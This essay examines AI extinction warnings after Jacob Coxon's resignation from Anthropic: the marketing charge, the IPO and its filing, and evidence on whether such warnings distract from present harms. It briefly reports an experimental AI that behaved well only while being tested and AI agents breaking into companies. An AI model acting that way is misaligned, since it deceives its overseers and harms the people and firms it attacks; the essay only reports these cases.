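Paddo (2026) reports in a personal blog post, *I Agree With Jacob*, that the thread had 169 million views within five days. This was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, also over safety, drew.

Coxon's finances make the marketing theory hard to apply to him. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their stock, and that he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still held stock in OpenAI, so he was not entirely disinterested and might have gained from hurting Anthropic, its competitor. But he accused OpenAI in the same posts, and of the more serious failing. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise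 safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to do so later.

Some of his colleagues agreed with him but kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks gave no figure but wrote that extinction, or something similarly bad, "could happen in the next few years". He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of what less responsible competitors would do. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports support from researchers at OpenAI as well.

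Amodei, too, largely sided with Coxon, saying, according to paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But under the plan Amodei published, Anthropic would keep building AI. Critics can use this position much more easily than anything Coxon wrote. Lazar and colleagues' 2023 challenge to shut down the data centers now applies directly to Amodei. The New Republic had already complained that the remedies in his essay, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, were too modest for someone who thinks civilization may be a year or two from disaster.

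People can believe that something is dangerous and keep doing it, particularly if they expect others to do it anyway. The New Republic itself rejects the simple charge of hypocrisy, arguing that if one company stopped, its employees would leave for competitors, its investors would sue and China would carry on. This explains why an executive who sincerely fears AI might keep building it, but if that fear does so little to change what a company does, the public can't rely on it for protection.

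The July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees is evidence that the worry was widespread before Coxon resigned. Nolan reports that senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among those who signed. The letter cannot have been a response to his posts, although it came a month after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. Meta had no such sale to promote, because it has been a public company since 2012. Signing was easy, since the employees were asking for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. Still, anyone trying to raise the price of AI stocks would be unlikely to ask for a way to slow AI development.

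### How investors reacted

Events in September seem to count against the idea that extinction warnings work as advertising. At the time of the resignation, Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that Hubinger's statement might complicate the sale, and Lennard noted that AI stocks fell in the days that followed.

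By October 1 the target date for Anthropic's IPO had moved to late November (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'*). Five weeks later, four people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that potential investors doubted even this date (*AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say*, 2026). On November 17 Anthropic still planned to list that Thursday. *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) called this "just about the worst time for the AI industry in recent memory".

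OpenAI's plans for a stock market debut had begun to slip toward 2027 before Coxon resigned. Within a week of the resignation, Altman was calling a debut "ill-advised", as Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*.

Coxon was not responsible for all of this. The break-ins had already alarmed people, opposition to data centers was growing, and share sales often run late for routine reasons. But there is little sign that the warning helped Anthropic sell anything. The critics have a stronger case over the longer term. Investors in the $30 billion deal early in the year valued Anthropic at $380 billion. A valuation of $2 trillion would be more than five times as high, and it would follow years in which the company had warned about AI more insistently than almost anyone. The warnings either attracted investors or didn't bother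 them.

Another way to check the charge is to look at what Anthropic tells investors. When a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a description of its business and of the risks to investors. Anthropic's filing of October 26 mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The discussion of risks fills 93 of 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*) and runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

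Most of that length has little to do with extinction. Companies list everything that could go wrong, including the loss of key staff, partly to protect themselves against later complaints from shareholders that they weren't warned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot". In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. If fear of extinction helped sell shares, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasize it in the filing.

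The filing also contains some of the best evidence for the critics. In a letter to investors, the founders write that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which is both a caution and a boast. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Coxon and the signers of the July letter were worried about the same process. So Anthropic does sell investors the capability it warns about, even if it would rather not discuss extinction with them.

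### Does the motive matter?

Industries usually play down the dangers of their products. Tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking causes cancer. By this standard, an AI company that admits its product might kill everyone is acting against its interests, and we should be more inclined to believe it. Even Seymour begins by calling such a warning "a strange publicity gambit".

Weapons are a closer comparison than tobacco, because the same abilities can make an AI useful and dangerous, whereas cancer is no part of a cigarette's appeal. An arms manufacturer is happy to advertise that its missile destroys the target, but not that the missile may turn back and hit the customer. Likewise, a warning that criminals could do terrible things with a powerful model makes fairly good advertising, but a warning that nobody knows how to make the model obey is an admission that the product is defective.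 Hubinger's statement was of this second kind, as are most warnings about unfriendly AI.

Many people who give such warnings have no AI to sell. Yudkowsky was writing about unfriendly AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and he wants to halt the research both companies depend on. Most of the AI researchers who took the danger seriously in the 2023 survey would gain nothing if Anthropic's share price rose. But few people are completely disinterested. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and Christiano has ties to OpenAI.

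A bad motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false. Phillips makes this point with the fable of the boy who cried wolf. He thinks people have good reason to be suspicious of Silicon Valley after the excitement over cryptocurrency and the metaverse, but in the fable there really is a wolf, and the earlier false alarms only make people slower to respond.

Motives matter a great deal when the only evidence is the speaker's word. VandeHei and Allen think it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen models that the public has not, though they admit that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". An outsider who has to take such claims on trust should give more weight to Coxon, who gave up stock, than to Amodei, who was about to sell some to the public. But much of the case for worrying about unfriendly AI is public. Anyone can examine the argument about instrumental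 convergence or read about the break-ins without having to consider who got rich.

### Who gains from dismissing the risk?

The same suspicion should apply to people who say there is nothing to fear. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which strict regulation could hurt. Aidan Gomez, who thinks the worry about extinction is misplaced, runs a company that sells AI models to businesses. The Pentagon official who dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin, works for a department that wants more capable AI for its own use. At the White House signing, Trump celebrated America's "very big lead" in AI and promised to keep it, which a slowdown might make harder.

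Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in reassuring people. Nolan reports that executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, since more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. A company can profit both from warning the public and from reassuring its customers, so neither message is worth much without evidence.

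*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) made a related complaint about Nature's editorial. It argued that a safety warning often threatens some people's interests, which gives them a reason to attack the character and motives of whoever gives it, and that good institutions learn to filter out such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Huw Price and Matthew Connelly have an interest of their own, since Price had been academic director of a Cambridge center that studies existential risk and Connelly was running it.

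Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets argued for hours that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. A NASA manager asked whether the company wanted to wait until April, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Over the program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

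As Price and Connelly acknowledge, the engineers' expertise was exceptionally clear in that case, because they had designed the part they were worried about. Nobody has designed a superintelligence, and the leading AI researchers disagree about the danger. NASA also had people whose job was to weigh the engineers' advice, though they did it badly. In 2023 no institution had that job for AI, and Price and Connelly thought this gave an influential journal like Nature a greater duty to be careful before dismissing the risk.

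## Must attention to one AI risk come at the expense of another?

A sincere warning can still do harm if it draws attention away from other warnings. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". She could be right even if superintelligence is possible and nobody profits from talk of existential threats.

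### Four alleged effects

Critics have mostly made this complaint in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda and colleagues turned it into a formal argument, which starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they call for self-regulation.
3. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
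4. It leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist one day.

The argument adds that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today, and concludes that it does distract.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. One of them, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the answers because he heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. According to the institute's profile of him, he also helped shape the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI.

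Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They are probably right about most of the money, but "no evidence" goes too far, because fears about AI helped justify founding OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. They add that investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. It could, but it also puts AI into more offices and police stations, which may increase present harms even if nobody is distracted from them.

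Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and philanthropists also take part. Swoboda and colleagues think the executives owe their influence to their companies' wealth, as tobacco and energy executives did. Lobbying for self-regulation could well draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms, but companies in many industries lobby for it without mentioning extinction.

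The paper's answer about how companies frame the discussion is now its most dated, because it came before Amodei's essay and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown in 2026. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies dwell on future risks. They noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reacted quickly in February 2024 when the company's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. They also cited whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to risks. A company that wanted everyone to discuss future dangers would be unlikely to silence the staff who worry about them. Swoboda and colleagues accept that talk of future risks could distract people if it concerned only abstract systems and explicitly played down current harms, but they think this would be a risky tactic, since frightened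 lawmakers might regulate AI sooner.

The paper's main example of a politician is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One governor's decisions can't show how legislatures in general behave. The paper also grants that a law could distract in principle, for instance if it placed no duties on companies until their AI reached some future level of ability.

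Swoboda and colleagues argue that even if all four effects are real, distraction need not follow, because attention and resources given to one risk are not always taken from another. Someone who starts to worry about extinction may consider many ways AI could go wrong, including some already happening. They do expect some trade-offs. For example, a person worried about present harms may want engineers to remove bias and abuse from training data, while a person worried about an AI takeover may think this does nothing to prevent a takeover.

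These replies weaken the argument, but they don't show that its conclusion is false. The conclusion would be true if extinction talk distracted people in even one way, including a way other than these four. For example, a journalist might drop a story about tenant-screening software to cover Jacob Coxon's resignation, even if no executive or politician encouraged it.

### When do two worries compete?

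In 2021 Acemoglu told readers of the Washington Post to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence", as Scott Alexander complained in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* Some of Alexander's readers defended Acemoglu, arguing that the public has a limited interest in AI, so interest in superintelligence leaves less for unemployment or autonomous weapons.

Alexander answered the next day in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* by applying the same reasoning to other subjects. Nobody says we should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality, because the two are so closely related that anger about one helps the campaign against the other. People also don't say we should worry about new COVID variants instead of obstruction in Congress, because those subjects have too little to do with each other.

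Perhaps some subjects are related closely enough to compete but not closely enough to help each other. Alexander looked for examples resembling the AI dispute, with a large speculative danger on one side and a smaller, visible one on the other. He came up with nuclear war versus the civil war then going on in Ethiopia, and preparing for pandemics versus treating today's pneumonia patients. He had never heard anyone ask the public to drop one concern in either pair for the other.

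Alexander borrowed two terms from economics. Two concerns are substitutes, like butter and margarine, if attention to one reduces attention to the other, and complements, like printers and ink, if attention to one increases attention to the other. Many pairs are neither. Vineyards and space programs both use labor and land, but nobody thinks of them as competitors. Alexander joked that, if the critics were right, near-term and long-term AI risk must be the only two substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe".

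This shows that the complaint is unusual, but people can compete for attention without saying so. Alexander himself suggests that campaigners may have a gentleman's agreement not to attack each other's causes unless they think the other cause is worthless. If so, the lack of such complaints about nuclear war and Ethiopia is very weak evidence about whether causes compete for attention.

The COVID-19 pandemic is a better test, because it suddenly gave everyone something new to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. Their concern about climate change hardly changed. But the share of location-tagged British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in its first months.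 Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but people did not worry less about climate change. So a new danger can take attention away from an old one even if nobody argues that it should.

Much depends on how closely the two subjects are related. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) studied 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky before and after war broke out between Iran, the United States and Israel on February 28, 2026. Users who reposted more about the new war also tended to repost much more about Israel and Palestine, which did not systematically lose its share of their activity. Nearly half of the users whose reposts about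 wars had mostly concerned Ukraine switched to reposting mostly about Iran, though many had gone back by the summer. Other political subjects lost the most, with their share of the average user's reposts falling by 3.9 percentage points.

Extinction and present harms have at least as much in common as those two Middle Eastern conflicts, since they involve the same technology and often the same companies. This is a reason to expect them to gain attention together. But people who repost about Gaza have an obvious reason to follow a war involving Israel, whereas people who campaign against biased software often think that extinction by AI is a fantasy, and may not welcome attention to it just because it also concerns AI.

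The two AI campaigns also have different leaders, whereas the same reformers usually complain about both police brutality and faked evidence, so a television interview with them helps both causes. When a program invites Eliezer Yudkowsky to talk about AI, Timnit Gebru does not gain a platform, and viewers who come to trust one of them may trust the other less. Even Alexander, who urged the two camps to work together, admitted he tends to disparage research on the risks of existing AI.

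The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that we should usually assume claims of distraction are false, because people who learn of a new danger from a technology rarely conclude that its other dangers are less frightening. He made an exception for political arguments in which opponents attack the weakest objection and ignore the rest. A campaigner with one strong objection can then lose by adding a weak one, and critics who find extinction far-fetched have reason to fear this.

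Mowshowitz also pointed out that remedies can conflict even when worries don't, though he was thinking mainly of different routes to catastrophe. Someone who fears that a few people will control AI may want to spread it widely, while someone who fears misalignment may want as few people as possible to have it. He thought such conflicts seldom arise between existential risks and everyday harms. But concentrated power is also one of the harms that critics would rather discuss, and more public interest would not resolve a disagreement about whether governments should monitor every large AI project.

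### A growing pool, in numbers

Suppose that AI receives 100 units of public attention, such as newspaper articles or minutes of television news, with 90 going to present harms and 10 to extinction. Warnings of extinction then double the total to 200 units, and the share for present harms falls from 90 to 60 percent. Present harms now receive 120 units, 30 more than before, even though a critic could truthfully complain that their share has dropped by a third.

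If the total doubles, present harms get less than before only if their share falls below 45 percent. If the total grows by half, they need a 60 percent share to stay level. In general, the break-even share is the old share divided by the factor by which the total grew.

The share of tweets about climate change fell by more than half, so their number also fell unless the total number of tweets more than doubled.

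But the result depends on why the total grew. Suppose ChatGPT would have doubled interest in AI anyway. Without the warnings, present harms would have kept 90 percent of 200 units, or 180. With the warnings, present harms get 120, which is 60 fewer but still more than they used to receive.

| Situation | Total | Share for present harms | Units for present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 100 | 90% | 90 |
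| Warnings double the total | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Total doubles without any warnings | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Warnings change the share but not the total | 100 | 60% | 60 |

This creates a difficulty for Swoboda and colleagues, who credit ChatGPT with the surge of interest in AI when they discuss investment, but suggest that talk of existential risk can increase attention to other risks when they discuss distraction. Both claims can be partly true, but the more of the growth ChatGPT explains, the less the warnings can have contributed. In the example, present harms benefit on balance only if the warnings brought in more than two-thirds of the 100 new units.

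Total attention can also shrink again. If the scare passes and the total returns to 100 units, but editors still give extinction 40 percent out of habit, present harms will get 60 units.

Extra attention to AI has to come from other subjects. If newspapers print more about AI, they print less about housing or malaria. People who campaign against biased software may not mind, but the 2023 Noema essay raised the concern that making extinction by AI a global priority would distract the world from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

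### Where the pool is fixed

The critics' case is much stronger when the time available is fixed, as it is at a two-day summit. When Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues defend this emphasis by comparing it to climate summits, which prioritize global warming over habitat loss and air pollution because warming needs a global response. This is a fair defense of one summit, as long as other meetings deal with the rest. But companies sell the same hiring software in many countries, so biased decisions are not simply a local problem.

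A legislator's time is also limited. If a committee holds only one hearing on AI this spring, any time it spends on wrongful arrests is time it can't spend on superintelligence, however interested the public becomes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) starts from governments' limited resources and sorts risks by their urgency and possible consequences. Some need a rapid response, while others need safeguards before release, long-term monitoring or routine management. Sorting risks this way reduces the competition a little, because different officials can shut down a fraud today and monitor a slow danger for years, but the agency still has to decide how many of each to hire.

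An issue that worries a majority of people can still get a lower priority than an equally serious one. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (2026) finds this in a mathematical model where two such issues compete for priority and people form their concern about one of them mainly by listening to others. If society is divided into two groups that don't listen to each other, concern about that issue builds up in one group and remains low in the other, so it gets a lower priority than its rival.

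Although the model is not about AI, it implies that extinction would probably get less attention than present harms, because nobody has experienced extinction and everyone who fears it learned to do so from someone else. The advantage of present harms is limited, though, since most people have never, as far as they know, had an algorithm reject their job application and have only read about it.

Alexander came closest to agreeing with the critics about money, since a grant round has a fixed budget. He recalled an article arguing that funders should support disabled people instead of looking for cures. That made sense to him because some agencies and charities set money aside for disability and must choose how to spend it. But he did not think AI funding worked this way, because money for research on long-term AI risk came from donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Elon Musk. He thought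 that if they lost interest in AI, the fund would probably support work on nuclear war or pandemics, and Musk would spend the money on some project of his own, so neither would give it to people studying biased algorithms.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a similar choice. If the arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, people who prioritize the distant future have more reason to support work on poverty, global health and climate change instead. For these donors, preventing extinction may compete for money mainly with causes like malaria nets. But Alexander was writing before governments set up AI safety institutes. A public institute with one budget for all the risks of AI is much more like the disability agency, because hiring a researcher to study loss of control leaves it less money to study discrimination.

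Researchers face the same choice in their careers. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes harms that AI causes because it is incompetent from harms that it causes because it is competent at the wrong thing. A researcher worried about incompetence may try to stop language models from making up facts. A researcher worried about an AI takeover has less reason to work on that, because a model that never makes a mistake could be more dangerous if its goals are bad.

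Some research helps with both present and future AI risks. Alexander's example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system. The same tools might explain why a program recommends refusing someone parole and reveal whether a future AI is hiding its real goals. One of his readers argued that people should therefore work only on today's problems, since this would also teach them about later ones. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander agreed in part, but thought that some preparation has to begin early. Programmers in 1970 could not have predicted the computers of 2000, but they could have seen that recording years with two digits would eventually cause trouble. He also mentioned an experimental AI that learned to recognize when researchers were testing it, behaved well during the test and resumed its bad behavior afterward. Studying such behavior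 in a harmless system helps with present risks as well as future ones, because a company could also use a hiring program that treats applicants fairly only during inspections.

### What researchers would have to measure

Survey experiments can show whether reading about extinction makes someone care less about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, says the existing experimental evidence counts against this kind of distraction. It leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. This matters because, in the pandemic studies, people kept worrying about climate change but talked about it less.

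To find out whether institutions are distracted, researchers would need to measure how much attention each risk gets, as well as its share of the total. They could record how many hours of hearings a legislature spends on wrongful arrests, how many inspectors a regulator assigns to hiring software, and how much money each funder gives to work on present harms. It would help to follow the same legislators, journalists and funders over several years, as Kalashi and colleagues followed the same Bluesky users. Otherwise a rise in concern about extinction could mean either that people had abandoned another cause or that newcomers had joined the debate.

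The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without the warnings. Researchers might compare countries where the same AI products arrived at the same time but newspapers gave Coxon's resignation very different amounts of coverage. If legislators in the countries with more coverage spent fewer hours on present harms, the critics would have good evidence of distraction, but if they spent more, the warnings probably helped. The comparison could still mislead, because newspapers may cover the resignation more heavily in countries that are already worried about AI.

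Researchers should also examine whether concern about other AI risks distracts from unfriendly AI. Mowshowitz believes campaigns about bias made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration that officials became less willing to listen to warnings about extinction.

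## Do warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms?

In the best experiments so far, reading about extinction by AI made people more worried about it but did not reliably reduce their worry about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three of these experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 10,800 people, about 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Both are political scientists at the University of Zurich with no obvious wish to defend the warnings, and Hoes called extinction by AI "sci-fi doom" in a post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

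### Five headlines about the end of the world

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

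Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In February 2024 they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi decided this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table gives the average change among people who had read about extinction. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

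| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines clearly had some effect, since people who read them thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. In February they also thought it more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines had distracted them from those harms.

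Only the May result for impact supports the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms, if they happened, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps a biased hiring program seems less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the effect did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one of each kind. The published figures for June are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales.

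Participants in June also thought that AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which, taken literally, would mean that a threat to humanity's existence is no more significant than job losses and misinformation. Either a ten-point scale is too short for the comparison, or many participants were not thinking of human extinction when they answered.

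### What the experiments leave out

Participants in these experiments could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a newspaper editor with one free page has to choose which to cover. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the extinction group shows the effect of reading a story about extinction, but not the effect of reading it instead of one about wrongful arrests.

The control group had also lived through 2023, when warnings of extinction were widely reported. If those warnings had already made people less concerned about bias, both groups would have begun the experiments with less concern, and the experiments could not have detected that earlier drop.

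Participants also saw only five headlines, and the test of distraction relied on what they said rather than what they later did. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced them for ideology and gender, but people who sign up for online studies may know more about AI than most. All three experiments took place more than two years before the break-ins and resignation of 2026. A headline about extinction may have more effect when readers have just heard that AI agents broke into real companies.

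In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones, a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The experiments support her claim, but they do not rule out that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible, a kind of distraction that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe in work cited by *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*.

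A longer encounter with the argument can change minds much more. At the Harvard event in March 2026, people heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and could ask questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk among 89 attendees rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. But the organizers asked only about existential risk, so the results don't show whether the newcomers became less concerned about present harms such as surveillance. Two more questions about present harms would have made the event a useful test of whether warnings of extinction distract from them.

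### What people searched for

During the pandemic, people in Britain tweeted less about climate change without worrying less about it. Warnings of extinction could similarly lead people to talk less about AI's present harms even if they remained just as concerned, and ratings of concern would not show the change.

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher looked for signs that people cared less about present harms after that spring's warnings, which included the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. He acknowledged that he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. He compared Google searches, the Twitter followings of prominent critics, grants to organizations that work on present harms, and new policies.

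The search data are the most detailed. The middle column of the table below shows how interest in each topic changed from the months just before the warnings, when ChatGPT was already available, to the months after. The last column shows the estimated effect of interest in extinction on interest in that topic, after adjusting for general interest in AI. Both columns are in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic usually vary. An asterisk marks an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

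| Search topic | Change after the warnings | Estimated effect of interest in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2* |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −0.5 | +0.1* |

Searches for most of the present harms went up, but the first two rows show why this does not settle whether warnings of extinction make people care less about those harms. Interest in AI ethics rose by a full standard deviation, but by this estimate it would have risen slightly more if nobody had been searching for extinction. The earlier example of the 200 units of attention has the same problem.

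The estimates in the last column also depend on the assumption that only general interest in AI affects both searches for extinction and searches for the other topics. This is almost certainly false, since a lawsuit, a new product or a popular film could easily affect both. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model eight days before the open letter appeared, so the effects of the two are very hard to separate. The researcher himself called this weak evidence, and noted that people search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI.

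Attention to critics is also a doubtful measure of attention to present harms. Several critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings, and the counts for Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, jumped suddenly. Journalists who write about extinction often want someone to dispute the risk, and Bender does that very well. Readers who then look her up may learn why she thinks the fear is absurd but nothing about present harms, such as those from tenant-screening software.

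The grants show the same pattern as the follower counts. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. But foundations often take many months to decide on a grant, so this one shows only that funding did not stop immediately. New policies, above all President Biden's executive order, covered present harms as well as catastrophic ones.

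Later search data suggest that interest in extinction was brief. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tracked worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" until September 2025. These searches peaked when the statement came out in May 2023 and were otherwise very low. Even Britain's AI Safety Summit that November had little effect on them.

A much larger surge came in August 2025, when people searched for "AI suicide" after news reports about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, which led to a lawsuit over a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero for years, rose at the same time. So did searches for "AI extinction", though by much less. A story about a present harm may therefore have drawn some attention to extinction, which is the reverse of what critics fear. These data do not cover algorithmic bias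 or AI ethics, so they can't show whether the increases of 2023 lasted. They also end a year before Jacob Coxon resigned.

### Which messages move people to act?

Warnings of extinction are unlikely to distract many people if most are unmoved by them. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI risks. One of their co-authors works at Blue State, a campaign agency, and another at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four are campaigners or close to campaigners, and they believe that extinction is a real danger. They wanted to learn which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative.

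A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. A message did well if people picked it as the most compelling much more often than as the least.

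Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The results do not divide neatly into present and future harms. Inequality, which critics of the AI industry often talk about, also did poorly, while weapons of mass destruction appealed to the oldest respondents and to Trump voters. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, people picked mental health messages as the most and the least compelling about equally often. Each theme had only three messages, so one awkward sentence can lower a whole theme's score, and better-written messages about extinction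 might do better.

This method cannot show whether the themes compete outside the test. Hoes and Gilardi let people worry about everything at once, but this test made them choose, so a vote for jobs could not also count for extinction. Someone who picked jobs 15 times might still be more willing to sign a petition about jobs after hearing about extinction. To find out, the researchers would have had to show both messages to some people and only the jobs message to others, then compare how many in each group signed.

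The test also didn't require anyone to act. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that scored highest may therefore produce fewer phone calls to Congress than its score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings of extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have experienced nothing comparable to a takeover by machines. All three reasons are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly for AI. The success of Yudkowsky and Soares's book with its Harvard audience suggests that some people respond very strongly to talk of death, though that audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

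The paper advises talking to the public about jobs and children first, then pressing for rules that would also help against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. So people who fear extinction are recommending more attention to present harms. The paper acknowledges that this could fail if governments stopped at something narrow, like age limits for chatbots. Critics may also dislike having their concerns used this way, but it is hard to call a campaign for independent audits of chatbots a distraction from the harm chatbots do.

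### What Americans feared in autumn 2026

The polls of September 2026 came after far more warnings than five headlines. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 38 percent of American adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

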